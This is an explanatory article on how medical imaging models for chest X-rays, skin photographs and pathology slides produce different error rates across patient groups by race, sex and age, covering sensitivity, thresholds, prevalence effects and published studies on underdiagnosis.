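# Why medical imaging models make different errors in different patient groups

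## Sensitivity, false positive rate and the decision threshold

A medical imaging model is a computer program that uses an X-ray, scan or photograph to estimate whether a patient has a particular disease. Developers train it on thousands of images with a recorded diagnosis. Hospitals can use it to sort urgent cases from routine ones or to give a radiologist a second reading. A model that does well on average may still make more errors, or different errors, in some patients than in others. Researchers have measured these differences between patients by race, sex, age and insurance status.

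Differences in error rates between patient groups have several possible explanations, and more than one can be true at once. The disease may be more common in one group. The patients may differ in age, in how ill they are, or in the machine used to take the image. One group may supply few of the training images, or its images may be mislabeled more often. The model may also infer a patient's group from the image and use it to make its prediction. Most of the evidence comes from chest X-rays. *Addressing fairness in artificial intelligence for medical imaging* (Ricci Lara, Echeveste and Ferrante, 2022) attributes the uneven coverage of medical specialties partly to a shortage of image collections that record patient demographics.

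### From image to score to call

Most of these models are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations whose settings are adjusted during training. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) describe the steps in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. The image passes through a series of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. These layers produce a list of numbers called features (1,024 of them in DenseNet-121, a network that several chest X-ray studies use). A final layer then multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A model for 14 conditions computes 14 such scores from the same features.

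To turn a model's score into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, the cut-off at or above which the model calls an image positive. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the harms are far from equal, since a missed pneumonia may delay life-saving treatment, while a false alarm may lead to unnecessary antibiotics. Researchers usually set one shared threshold for all patients. Glocker and colleagues, for instance, chose the one that gave a false positive rate of 20% over the whole patient population.

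Comparing the model's calls with the truth gives measures such as sensitivity and false positive rate. A "finding" here is whatever the model looks for, such as fluid around the lungs.

- Sensitivity, or the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of images with the finding that the model calls positive.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of images without the finding that the model calls positive. Specificity is 1 minus this rate.
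- Youden's J is sensitivity minus false positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that guesses.
- Prevalence is the share of all images that have the finding.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive calls that are correct.

Sensitivity is calculated only from patients who have the disease, and the false positive rate only from patients who don't, so neither calculation includes the disease's prevalence. Positive predictive value is calculated from both kinds of patient, so it does include prevalence. In an invented example, a model has the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate in two groups of 1,000 patients, with one image per patient, and the disease is four times as common in group A as in group B.

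| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 50 |
| – called positive | 160 | 40 |
| – called negative (missed) | 40 | 10 |
| Patients without the disease | 800 | 950 |
| – called positive (false alarm) | 80 | 95 |
| – called negative | 720 | 855 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% (160 of 240) | 30% (40 of 135) |

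A positive call is right two times in three in group A and less than one time in three in group B, although the model errs at the same rates in both. The general formula is

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence)).

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns that two other common measures, accuracy and the F1 score (the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value), also change with prevalence. In the table, F1 is 0.73 for group A and 0.43 for group B. Anyone who compared the groups by F1 alone would conclude that the model works much worse in group B.

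"Equal performance" has no single meaning. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cites a mathematical result that when prevalence differs between two groups, only a perfect model can have equal sensitivity, equal false positive rates and equal predictive value in both. Requiring a model to call the same share of each group positive doesn't help much either, because even a flawless model can fail that test. Ricci Lara and colleagues give the example of two groups with prevalences of 40% and 20%, where a flawless model would call 40% of the first group and 20% of the second positive.

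### Equal AUROC, unequal errors

Many papers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random image with the finding scores higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can hide a difference between groups.

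In a hypothetical group of eight images, the four with the disease score 0.80, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40, and the four without it score 0.60, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.10. The diseased image has the higher score in 14 of the 16 possible pairs of a diseased and a healthy image, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. With a threshold of 0.5, three diseased images and one healthy image score at or above the threshold, which gives a sensitivity of 75% and a false positive rate of 25%. In a second group, every score is 0.15 higher. The images are in the same order, so the AUROC is the same, but all four diseased images and two of the healthy ones are now at or above the threshold. Sensitivity is therefore 100% and the false positive rate is 50%. Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false positive rate, is 0.50 in both groups.

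Glocker and colleagues trained a model on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, and tested it for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The AUROC was 0.86 for both White and Black patients. At the shared threshold, sensitivity was 77% for White patients and 71% for Black patients, and the false positive rates were 21% and 16%. Youden's J hardly differed (0.56 and 0.55). They conclude that most gaps of this kind mean that a model performs differently in a group, not necessarily better or worse. That is a fair description of how well the scores separate sick from healthy patients. It is less reassuring for patients with an effusion, because the model missed 29% of the effusions in Black patients' images and 23% of those in White patients' images.

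### Why a false positive can be a missed illness

Much of the research on chest X-rays concerns the label "no finding", which the large datasets include alongside labels for single diseases. The label is positive when no listed disease is reported, so a model trained on it gives high scores to X-rays that look healthy. A positive call therefore means "healthy", the reverse of the usual meaning, and a false positive is a sick patient whom the model calls healthy.

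When the label is "no finding", a positive result means that the model judges the patient healthy, so the usual meanings of the metrics reverse. The false positive rate is the share of sick patients' images that the model passes as healthy, which Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues call the underdiagnosis rate. A high rate means that sick people are sent to the back of the queue, whereas for a disease label it would mean needless alarms. A false negative is a healthy patient flagged as ill, which they call overdiagnosis, and high sensitivity means that the model correctly clears most healthy patients. A group with a high prevalence of "no finding" is healthier, at least by its X-rays.

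A false positive for "no finding" is an image that shows disease but is classified as healthy. On MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from Boston, Glocker and colleagues found an AUROC for this label of 0.85 in both White and Black patients, but false positive rates of 19% and 25% respectively. The model also correctly classified more of the healthy Black patients as healthy (80%, against 75% for White patients). The effusion result shows the same tendency, although the difference in false positive rates is reversed, because a model that is less likely to classify Black patients as ill has a lower false positive rate for them on a disease label and a higher one on "no finding".

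Who counts as sick also depends on how uncertain findings are labelled. The software behind CheXpert assigns "no finding" only if the report mentions no disease as present or uncertain. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues assigned it whenever no disease was marked as definitely present, so a patient whose only finding was "possible pneumonia" counted as healthy.

### The public chest X-ray datasets

Three collections supply most of the data for this research. The figures below come from the papers that introduced them, *MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019), *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) and *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017). The appendix of *ChestX-ray8* describes the enlarged version now known as NIH ChestX-ray14. The patient count for that version comes from Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues.

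| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | NIH ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | Stanford Hospital, California | NIH Clinical Center, Bethesda |
| Years | 2011–2016 | 2002–2017 | 1992–2015 |
| Images | 377,110 | 224,316 | 112,120 |
| Patients | 65,379 | 65,240 | 30,805 |
| "No finding" | 33% of studies | 9% of studies | 54% of images |
| Race on record | For part of the patients | Yes, since a later release | No |

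A "study" is one examination, which may include a frontal and a side view. The rates of "no finding" vary widely because the datasets come from different hospitals and use different lists of diseases. Every patient in MIMIC-CXR had come to the emergency department at some point, and about a third of the images are from portable machines. CheXpert includes both inpatients and outpatients. The NIH Clinical Center is a research hospital that admits people because its institutes are studying their illness.

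In all three, software extracted the labels from reports that radiologists had written during routine care. The CheXpert tool uses fixed rules to search the summary of a report for phrases that name one of the listed observations, classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and combine the mentions into one label per observation. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, ran this tool and a second one, NegBio, on the Boston reports. Wang and colleagues wrote their own rules for the NIH reports. Such tools make mistakes, and in the test by Irvin and colleagues, the CheXpert tool was least reliable at recognising "no finding". Studies that use these labels count a model's output as an error whenever it disagrees with the software's label, even if that label is wrong.

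All three datasets record age and sex. MIMIC-CXR also has race and insurance type, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues explain that the hospital collected these only for patients admitted to intensive care, so about 100,000 X-rays lack them. In 2021, CheXpert offered only age and sex. Later studies could use self-reported race, though *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) lists it as unknown for 28% of the patients. *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) released race, ethnicity and insurance type along with the reports. The insurance entry is the patient's status in February 2024, years after the last X-ray in the collection, so it is a weak guide to their circumstances at the time of the examination.

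Race in these records is a social category. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) define it as a "social, political, and legal construct" that combines how others see a person with how the person identifies, and they warn against confusing it with genetic ancestry. Race is often self-reported, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that the same person's answer may vary with age or social position. The categories are also coarse. In MIMIC-CXR, "Hispanic" is an alternative to "White" and "Black", while CheXpert Plus lists ethnicity separately from race.

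### Four ways in which groups can differ

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) classifies the ways in which the images a model is trained on can differ from the images it is used on. The same terms also describe differences between patient groups within one dataset.

- Prevalence shift is a difference in how common the disease is.
- Population shift is a difference in who the patients are, for example in age or in severity of illness.
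- Acquisition shift is a difference in how the images are taken, for example in scanner, exposure or view.
- Annotation shift is a difference in how the same image appearance is labelled.

The invented groups A and B above show prevalence shift alone. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) calls this "label shift". Prevalence differs between groups, but images of patients with the disease have the same distribution in every group, and so do images of patients without it. Within each of these two sets of patients, the model's scores then also have the same distribution in every group, so a shared threshold gives every group the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate. As an example of annotation shift, *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes a language model that extracts labels from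 reports in several languages but is less accurate in some of them.

Patient groups usually differ in more than one way. Castro and colleagues give the example of a brain tumour model trained mostly on older patients with a powerful scanner, then used on younger patients with an ordinary one. The scanner affects image quality, while age affects both how the brain looks and how common each type of tumour is. In MIMIC-CXR, Black patients are on average five years younger than White patients, and 38% of their images are labelled "no finding", compared with 29% for White patients.

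## Chest X-ray models that miss disease more often in some groups

In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues tested whether chest X-ray models label sick patients as healthy more often in some groups than in others. They were concerned with triage, which separates urgent cases from routine ones, and considered this mistake potentially worse than a wrong diagnosis. A patient with a wrong diagnosis still receives care, and the clinician can use symptoms and other tests to correct it.

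### The 2021 study

The team trained separate DenseNet-121 models on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, NIH ChestX-ray14 and a combined dataset of 707,626 images from all three. The combined dataset kept only the eight labels shared by all three, including "no finding". Between 6% and 10% of the images in each dataset served as the test set, and no patient had images in both the training and test sets. The models received only the images, without the patients' race, sex, age or insurance.

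Training is partly random, so the team trained each model five times with different random seeds and averaged the results. For each dataset, they used the same threshold for all patients, choosing the one that gave the highest F1 score. The F1 score of a whole population depends most on the groups with the most images. In MIMIC-CXR, 68% of the images with a recorded race came from White patients, 19% from Black patients and 6% from Hispanic patients.

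The last three rows of the table list the groups with the highest underdiagnosis rate, which is the share of sick patients the model labeled healthy.

| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | NIH ChestX-ray14 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 371,858 | 223,648 | 112,120 | 707,626 |
| Test images | 36,421 | 22,274 | 6,373 | 65,068 |
| AUROC, average over labels | 0.834 | 0.805 | 0.835 | 0.859 |
| Sex | Women | Women | Men | Women |
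| Age | Under 20 | 20–40 | Over 80 | Under 20 |
| Age, among women only | Under 20 | 20–40 | Under 20 | Under 20 |

In MIMIC-CXR, which also included race and insurance, the rate was higher for Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The authors used insurance as a rough stand-in for income. They left out patients with Medicare, which mainly covers people aged 65 and over, because age could explain a difference in their error rate.

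The paper charts the groups' rates without printing the values, so their size is easier to judge from related work. For race, a separate model trained on MIMIC-CXR gave the rates quoted earlier, 19% for White patients and 25% for Black patients. For sex, *Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis*, an early version of the study, describes the CheXpert rate as only slightly higher for women than for men. Age makes a far larger difference. *CheXclusion* (2020), by four of the same five authors, measured the sensitivity of the models that the 2021 study later reused. In CheXpert, sensitivity for "no finding" differed by 60 percentage points between the age groups with the highest and lowest values. That was the largest age gap of any label, and the smallest, for support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, was 8 points. The 60-point gap is in how often the model correctly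 clears healthy patients, so it is not a gap in underdiagnosis rates, but it gives an idea of how differently one model can treat young and old patients.

Patients in two of the affected groups often had a higher rate of missed disease than either group as a whole. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than White women. The highest rates were in patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. The smallest combined groups did not consistently have the highest rates, so a lack of data alone probably doesn't explain the differences. The authors excluded groups with 15 or fewer members because their rates would be unreliable.

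In the NIH dataset, unlike the other two, men had a higher underdiagnosis rate than women, and patients over 80 had the highest rate of any age group. The authors attribute this partly to small numbers, since the test set has only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80. The underdiagnosis rate is calculated from images that do show disease, but those must be few as well, because patients over 80 supply 1% of the dataset, which would be about 64 of the 6,373 test images. Small numbers can't explain the result for men, who supply 56% of the images. The NIH dataset also differs from the other two in ways that might matter. It was labelled with different software, comes from research patients, has no side views, and shares only seven disease labels with the others, so "no finding" rules out a different set of diseases.

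In most groups, a high underdiagnosis rate went with a low overdiagnosis rate. For example, the model labeled sick women healthy more often than it did sick men, but labeled healthy women ill less often than it did healthy men. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reasoned that a model that was just less accurate for women would make more errors of both kinds. They concluded that the models selectively underdiagnose these groups, although a shared threshold can produce the same pattern when one group's scores are higher overall.

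The study also reports how often a patient is ill when the model has found nothing. This rate was lower for women and younger patients, even though their underdiagnosis rate was higher. Both results can be true because young patients are so often healthy. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 young patients are ill, and the model gives a clear result to 30 of them and to 800 of the 900 healthy ones. Of 1,000 older patients, 600 are ill, and the model gives a clear result to 60 of them and to 240 of the 400 healthy ones. The underdiagnosis rate is 30% for the young and 10% for the old. Yet only 30 of the 830 young patients with a clear result are ill (4%), compared with 60 of the 300 older ones (20%), so a doctor has more reason to doubt a clear result for an older patient.

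Some diseases are easier to miss than others. The sick patients whom the models labeled as healthy were more likely than other sick patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have a pleural effusion.

### The exchange in Nature Medicine

*Nature Medicine*, which had published the study, printed two critical comments and a reply in 2022. The first comment, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022), disputed what the measured rates mean but not the rates themselves.

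Bernhardt and colleagues first object to using a single threshold for all patient groups, because the groups in these datasets differ in age and in how often they are healthy. In CheXpert, "no finding" applies to 7% of White, 9% of Asian and 9% of Black women over 40, but to 15% of White, 14% of Asian and 21% of Black women under 40. With a single threshold, they expect sensitivity and false positive rate to differ between such groups and to rise or fall together, much as the 2021 study reported. Differences in prevalence alone would not produce this pattern, as in the invented example of groups A and B. The groups must also differ in some other way. For example, young patients might have milder disease that is harder to see, or the model might pick up on age itself.

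The remedy depends on the cause. If the groups differ only in patient characteristics and disease prevalence, the same signs on an X-ray mean the same disease in everyone, and developers can reweight the training data or adjust thresholds. If doctors have overlooked disease in one group, the labels are wrong, and Bernhardt and colleagues see little remedy except to label the images again. They argue that researchers can't distinguish these situations if they define underdiagnosis simply as a higher false positive rate.

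The second objection is that the test images were randomly split from the same datasets as the training images, so their labels have the same faults. A model that has copied the doctors' mistakes could therefore look fair, and one that recognises disease the doctors overlooked could look biased. Bernhardt and colleagues added that they were not claiming the models were fair.

In the other comment, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) argued that researchers must account for confounders before they attribute a difference to a patient group. A confounder is something that differs between the groups and also affects the error rate. For example, Black patients in MIMIC-CXR are younger on average than White patients, and younger patients have a higher underdiagnosis rate, so age could explain part of the difference by race. The 2021 study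 left out Medicare for this reason, but it did not adjust for age in its overall comparisons by race and for Medicaid.

*Diagnosis*, a short news article about the exchange (Lee, 2022), reports that the researchers conceded points in their reply about the role of prevalence, the difficulty of training on biased data and the use of software to assign the "no finding" label. They maintained that the datasets contain biases and that developers must deal with these before hospitals use such models.

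The two sides were partly answering different questions. The 2021 paper had already argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even where prevalence differs, because a sick patient whom the model ranks as low priority is at a disadvantage whatever the reason. That argument still holds despite the objections, as long as the labels are roughly right. The paper also suggested that the models amplify doctors' existing failure to diagnose these groups, but its design can't support that claim. Its only record of who was ill came from the doctors' own reports, so it had no independent way to identify patients the doctors had missed.

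### Foundation models

The 2021 study suggested that the differences came from the data and that other algorithms would therefore give similar results. Later work on foundation models partly tests this. These are large networks that developers train once on a broad collection of data, so that others can adapt them to many tasks with few labelled images of their own.

In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined a foundation model that Google had trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, over 700,000 of them from India and the rest from the United States. Users can't change this model. They send it an image, receive a list of features, and train a smaller model on those features. The team trained three such smaller models on CheXpert, ranging from a single layer to five hidden layers, and compared them with a DenseNet-121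 trained on the same images in the ordinary way. The data consisted of 127,118 images from 42,884 Asian, Black and White patients. For each model, the team applied one threshold to all groups, set to give a false positive rate of 20% overall. They also resampled the test set so that the groups had similar ages and rates of disease.

The next table compares the DenseNet-121 with the simplest model built on Google's features.

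| Finding | Model | Sensitivity, White | Sensitivity, Black | FPR, White | FPR, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | DenseNet-121 | 78% | 72% | 21% | 18% |
| Pleural effusion | Google features | 73% | 62% | 21% | 17% |
| Enlarged heart | DenseNet-121 | 75% | 81% | 18% | 25% |
| Enlarged heart | Google features | 61% | 69% | 17% | 25% |

The model built on Google's features missed 38% of effusions in images of Black patients and 27% in images of White patients. Across the team's three models, Youden's J for Black patients was 10.7% to 11.6% below the average for all groups. A different threshold would not fully close this gap, because the AUROC was also lower for Black patients, at 0.81 compared with 0.84 for White patients. The direction of the gap depended on the disease. Both models found enlarged hearts more often in Black patients, but also raised more false alarms for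 them.

For "no finding", the models performed worst on women, whose Youden's J was between 6.8% and 7.8% below average. The simplest model wrongly labeled 21% of sick women and 19% of sick men as healthy, and correctly labeled 76% of healthy women and 82% of healthy men. Women had more errors of both kinds, unlike in the 2021 study, where groups with more of one kind had fewer of the other. On this balanced test set, underdiagnosis rates for Black and White patients differed by no more than about one percentage point.

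Glocker and colleagues also compared the networks' features between the sexes and between each pair of racial groups. They did this along the three directions in which the features varied most, which also separated sick from healthy patients. Ten of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference with Google's network, and four did with the DenseNet-121. The team concluded that Google's foundation model may be unsafe for clinical use. They could not tell where the differences came from because too little was known about the foundation model's training data. All three models built on it were also less accurate overall than the DenseNet-121, so the results are stronger evidence about this network than about foundation models in general.

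*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines CheXzero, which, unlike Google's network, was trained without disease labels. CheXzero learned from the images in MIMIC-CXR and the radiologists' written reports. To detect pneumonia, it compares the X-ray with two sentences, one stating that the patient has pneumonia and one that the patient doesn't, and measures which fits the image better. In theory, such a model has less opportunity to learn mistakes from disease labels. The team tested it on the three datasets of the 2021 study, as well as on PadChest from Spain and VinDr-CXR from Vietnam.

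On MIMIC-CXR, the results for "no finding" resembled the 2021 results. The underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, for Black patients and for patients aged 18 to 40, and higher still for some combinations of these groups, such as Black women. The rate for women aged 18 to 40 was about 20 percentage points higher than the rate for women over 80. Again, the groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis. The group sizes in this analysis are those of the whole dataset, so the analysis probably includes images that CheXzero was trained on.

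Yang and colleagues used PadChest to test the model on findings for which it had been given no labels in training. They selected 48 findings that had more than 100 images each and that the model detected reasonably well, with an AUROC of at least 0.7. For 31 of these, the share of cases missed differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women. For 45, it differed by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The largest gaps deserve little weight. For tracheostomy tubes, the age gap was 100 points because the model missed every tube in one age group and none in the other, but there were only 163 such images across all ages, so one of the two groups may have contained only a handful.

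The study compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images with expert labels. The model matched or outperformed them at detecting an enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened outline of the heart and the centre of the chest), pleural effusion and lung opacity, with an AUROC between 0.917 and 0.938 for these findings. But the differences in how often disease was missed between men and women, young and old, and Black and White patients were larger for the model than for the radiologists' average. The study found a similar result on VinDr-CXR for the attributes recorded there.

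This would be important if it held up, because the model would be adding differences of its own to those in human readings. But the comparison rests on few patients. Black patients supply about 5% of CheXpert's images, which would be some 36 of the 666, and only those with the disease count towards the share missed. The paper reports a p-value of about 10⁻⁹² for the comparison by race, which is far more certainty than so few patients can support. The value is probably that small because the team drew 1,000 random resamples from the same images. Three radiologists are also too few to represent the profession, a limitation that Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

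A DenseNet trained on disease labels was about as accurate overall as CheXzero, which was trained without them. CheXzero had smaller differences between patient groups on MIMIC-CXR, but the DenseNet generally had smaller ones on the other four datasets. Training without disease labels therefore did not remove the differences, and whether it reduced them depended on the dataset.

*Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, a conference abstract by Chavoshi, Li and colleagues, reports the largest of these comparisons, covering 1,304,022 images. They tested how well three foundation models (Rad-DINO, CheXagent and Google's) tell normal X-rays from abnormal ones, using two methods to classify images from each model's features. The simpler method compared an image with a typical normal and a typical abnormal example, built from a balanced mix of patients. The other trained a separate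 classifier, XGBoost, on the features.

XGBoost was much more accurate, raising the AUROC for frontal views from 0.83 to 0.95 for Rad-DINO, from 0.87 to 0.97 for CheXagent and from 0.87 to 0.96 for Google's model. Differences between groups persisted, measured as the gap between the best and the worst group. CheXagent had the smallest average gaps, at 6.7 percentage points for both underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis. Google's model had the largest for underdiagnosis (8.4 points) and Rad-DINO the largest for overdiagnosis (9.6 points). With both methods, the gaps were widest by age, at up to 27.8 points for underdiagnosis and 29.8 for overdiagnosis. A gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of groups compared, so age, which was split into more groups than sex, would tend to show a wider gap. But with this many images, chance is unlikely to account for gaps of nearly 30 points.

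### What is consistent across the models

When these studies compare age, race and sex, they find the widest gaps between age groups. In MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, the models label sick patients as healthy at the highest rate among the young. But Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, trained new models for "no finding" on MIMIC-CXR and found a much lower AUROC in older patients, which means the models were worse at telling sick from healthy in that group. Which age group is worse off therefore depends on whether one measures missed illness or AUROC.

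The results for race are consistent within MIMIC-CXR, where three different sets of models labelled sick Black patients as healthy more often. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this at a fixed threshold, and also found that the models correctly cleared more of the healthy Black patients. They found no significant difference in AUROC between Black and White patients. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 models, one for each combination of 13 findings and nine pretrained networks, in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert separately. No model showed a significant difference in AUROC by race in either dataset, so the lower AUROC for effusion in Black patients with Google's network looks like an exception. However, the false positive rate differed significantly by race in 107 of the models in one dataset and 54 in the other, with median differences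 of 12 and 6 percentage points. The racial group with the fewest false positives also tended to have the most missed disease.

Differences by sex are less consistent across datasets. The underdiagnosis rate was higher for women in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert but higher for men in the NIH data, and the gap was sometimes small.

Most of these studies use the same few datasets and the same software-generated labels, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between the same number of independent studies would be. The evidence on race is especially narrow because only two of the five public datasets in these studies record patients' race.

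## Differences found in skin, eye, breast and tissue images

Chest X-ray models mostly rank patients equally well in each racial group, but their error rates at a shared threshold differ between groups. Some models for skin photographs and tumour tissue slides also had a lower AUROC in one group, which changing the threshold can't correct. In breast screening, two large British studies found no notable differences, but they compared AI with human readers rather than one group of women with another.

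### Skin photographs

Dermatology datasets usually record skin type instead of race, using the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). The scale describes how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, and *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* warns that it was never meant as a general measure of skin tone.

*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Diverse Dermatology Images, a set of 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics. Every lesion was biopsied, so the labels "benign" and "malignant" are based on tissue examined under a microscope rather than on someone's reading of the photograph. For each lesion on dark skin (types V and VI), the team looked for one on light skin (types I and II) with the same diagnosis, in a patient of the same sex and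 similar age. If there was no exact match, they used a similar lesion that kept the balance of cancers and benign lesions. The dark-skin group has 48 cancers among 207 images and the light-skin group has 49 among 208, so a difference in cancer prevalence can't explain a difference in results between them.

The team tested three existing models. ModelDerm is available online, DeepDerm follows the design of a well-known 2017 skin cancer classifier, and the third model was trained on HAM10000, a public collection of magnified skin images. The models' AUROCs fell from between 0.88 and 0.94 on their original test data to between 0.56 and 0.67 on the new images. Three dermatologists also judged the photographs, and the last row of the table gives their combined result.

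| | AUROC, light | AUROC, dark | Sensitivity, light | Sensitivity, dark | FPR, light | FPR, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | 41% | 12% | 25% | 11% |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 69% | 23% | 62% | 32% |
| HAM10000 model | 0.72 | 0.57 | 2% | 6% | 1% | 1% |
| Dermatologists | 0.75 | 0.62 | 84% | 40% | 40% | 21% |

ModelDerm and DeepDerm called fewer lesions malignant on dark skin, whether or not the lesions were cancerous. This resembles the chest X-ray results for pleural effusion in Black patients. But the two skin models were also worse at distinguishing cancers from benign lesions on dark skin, where DeepDerm did no better than chance. The differences in AUROC are less certain than those in sensitivity. For example, ModelDerm's 95% confidence intervals for AUROC overlap, at 0.55 to 0.73 for light skin and 0.46 to 0.64 for dark skin. The HAM10000 model missed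 nearly every cancer in both groups because the threshold from its original data was far too high for these photographs.

The groups are also not closely matched by type of cancer. Common diagnoses such as melanoma account for 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin but only 16 of the 48 on dark skin. When Daneshjou and colleagues left out uncommon diseases, ModelDerm's AUROC was about the same for both groups (0.68 for light skin and 0.70 for dark), while the other two models still did worse on dark skin. ModelDerm's sensitivity remained lower on dark skin (25% against 45%), but the 25% represents only four of 16 cancers. Part of the original gap therefore probably comes from rare cancers, and the evidence for the rest is limited.

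The dermatologists, who saw only the photographs, also missed a larger share of cancers on dark skin than on light skin. (The paper's main text gives their sensitivity as 72% on light skin and 59% on dark, but the p-value beside those figures fits the 84% and 40% in its table.) For common diseases, their AUROC was almost equal, at 0.80 for light skin and 0.81 for dark, but they recognised 93% of the cancers on light skin and 62% of those on dark skin. Clinicians' errors can therefore also differ between patient groups. Within each skin-tone group, the dermatologists had higher sensitivity than the AI, but also a higher false positive rate than ModelDerm.

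Daneshjou and colleagues then fine-tuned the two models whose settings they could change, training them further on part of the new collection. DeepDerm's AUROC rose to 0.72 for light skin and 0.74 for dark skin, and the HAM10000 model's rose to 0.74 and 0.77. This closed the gap in AUROC, but each test set held only about ten cancers on dark skin. The team repeated the procedure with 20 random splits, all drawn from the same 48 cancers. Fine-tuning also exposed the models to uncommon diseases and to Stanford's smartphone photographs, so the improvement can't be attributed to skin tone alone.

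A later test on the same images found no consistent disadvantage for dark skin. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the features from each of four networks, which they left unchanged. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, differed by 0.10 to 0.18 between the best and worst skin type groups. A network trained on skin cancer did worst on the lightest skin, and a general-purpose one did worst on the darkest. With only 55 to 77 test images per group, gaps of this size could easily arise by chance.

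The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Kunwor and colleagues trained their classifiers on photographs of all skin types from this collection. Their models are therefore more like Daneshjou's after fine-tuning than before it. Lotfinia and colleagues also trained classifiers on varied skin types, and found no significant difference in AUROC between skin types.

Unfamiliar diseases reduced the accuracy of Kunwor and colleagues' skin cancer network far more than skin tone did. Its balanced accuracy was 0.62 on the kind of images it was trained on and 0.21 on a collection dominated by other conditions, such as eczema and infections. In a clinic whose patients have darker skin and different diseases, staff could easily mistake the effect of the diseases for an effect of skin tone.

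Across the wider literature, models still tend to perform better on light skin. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found a pooled AUROC of about 0.88. Accuracy tended to be higher for skin types I to III than for types IV to VI. Performance was also lower in community clinics and on smartphone images.

### Tumour tissue

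Pathology models analyse digital scans of thin slices of tissue. Many predict the type or mutations of a cancer that has already been diagnosed, so an error can lead to the wrong treatment rather than a missed cancer.

Vaidya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Demographic bias in misdiagnosis by computational pathology models*, built models for three such tasks. With common methods, the AUROC was higher for White than for Black patients by 3.0% for breast cancer subtypes, 10.9% for lung cancer subtypes and 16.0% for IDH1 mutations in brain tumours. The last two gaps are large, and unlike most of the racial differences in chest X-ray models, they reflect differences in how well the models rank patients. The training data came mainly from White patients. *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models*, an account from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind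 the study, reports that there were over 4,300 test patients but that some demographic groups were small.

Standard corrections, such as giving more weight to under-represented patients in training, helped only a little. Replacing the network that extracts features with a foundation model helped more than applying those corrections to weaker networks, though some of the gap remained. On chest X-rays, by contrast, foundation models did not consistently reduce the differences between groups.

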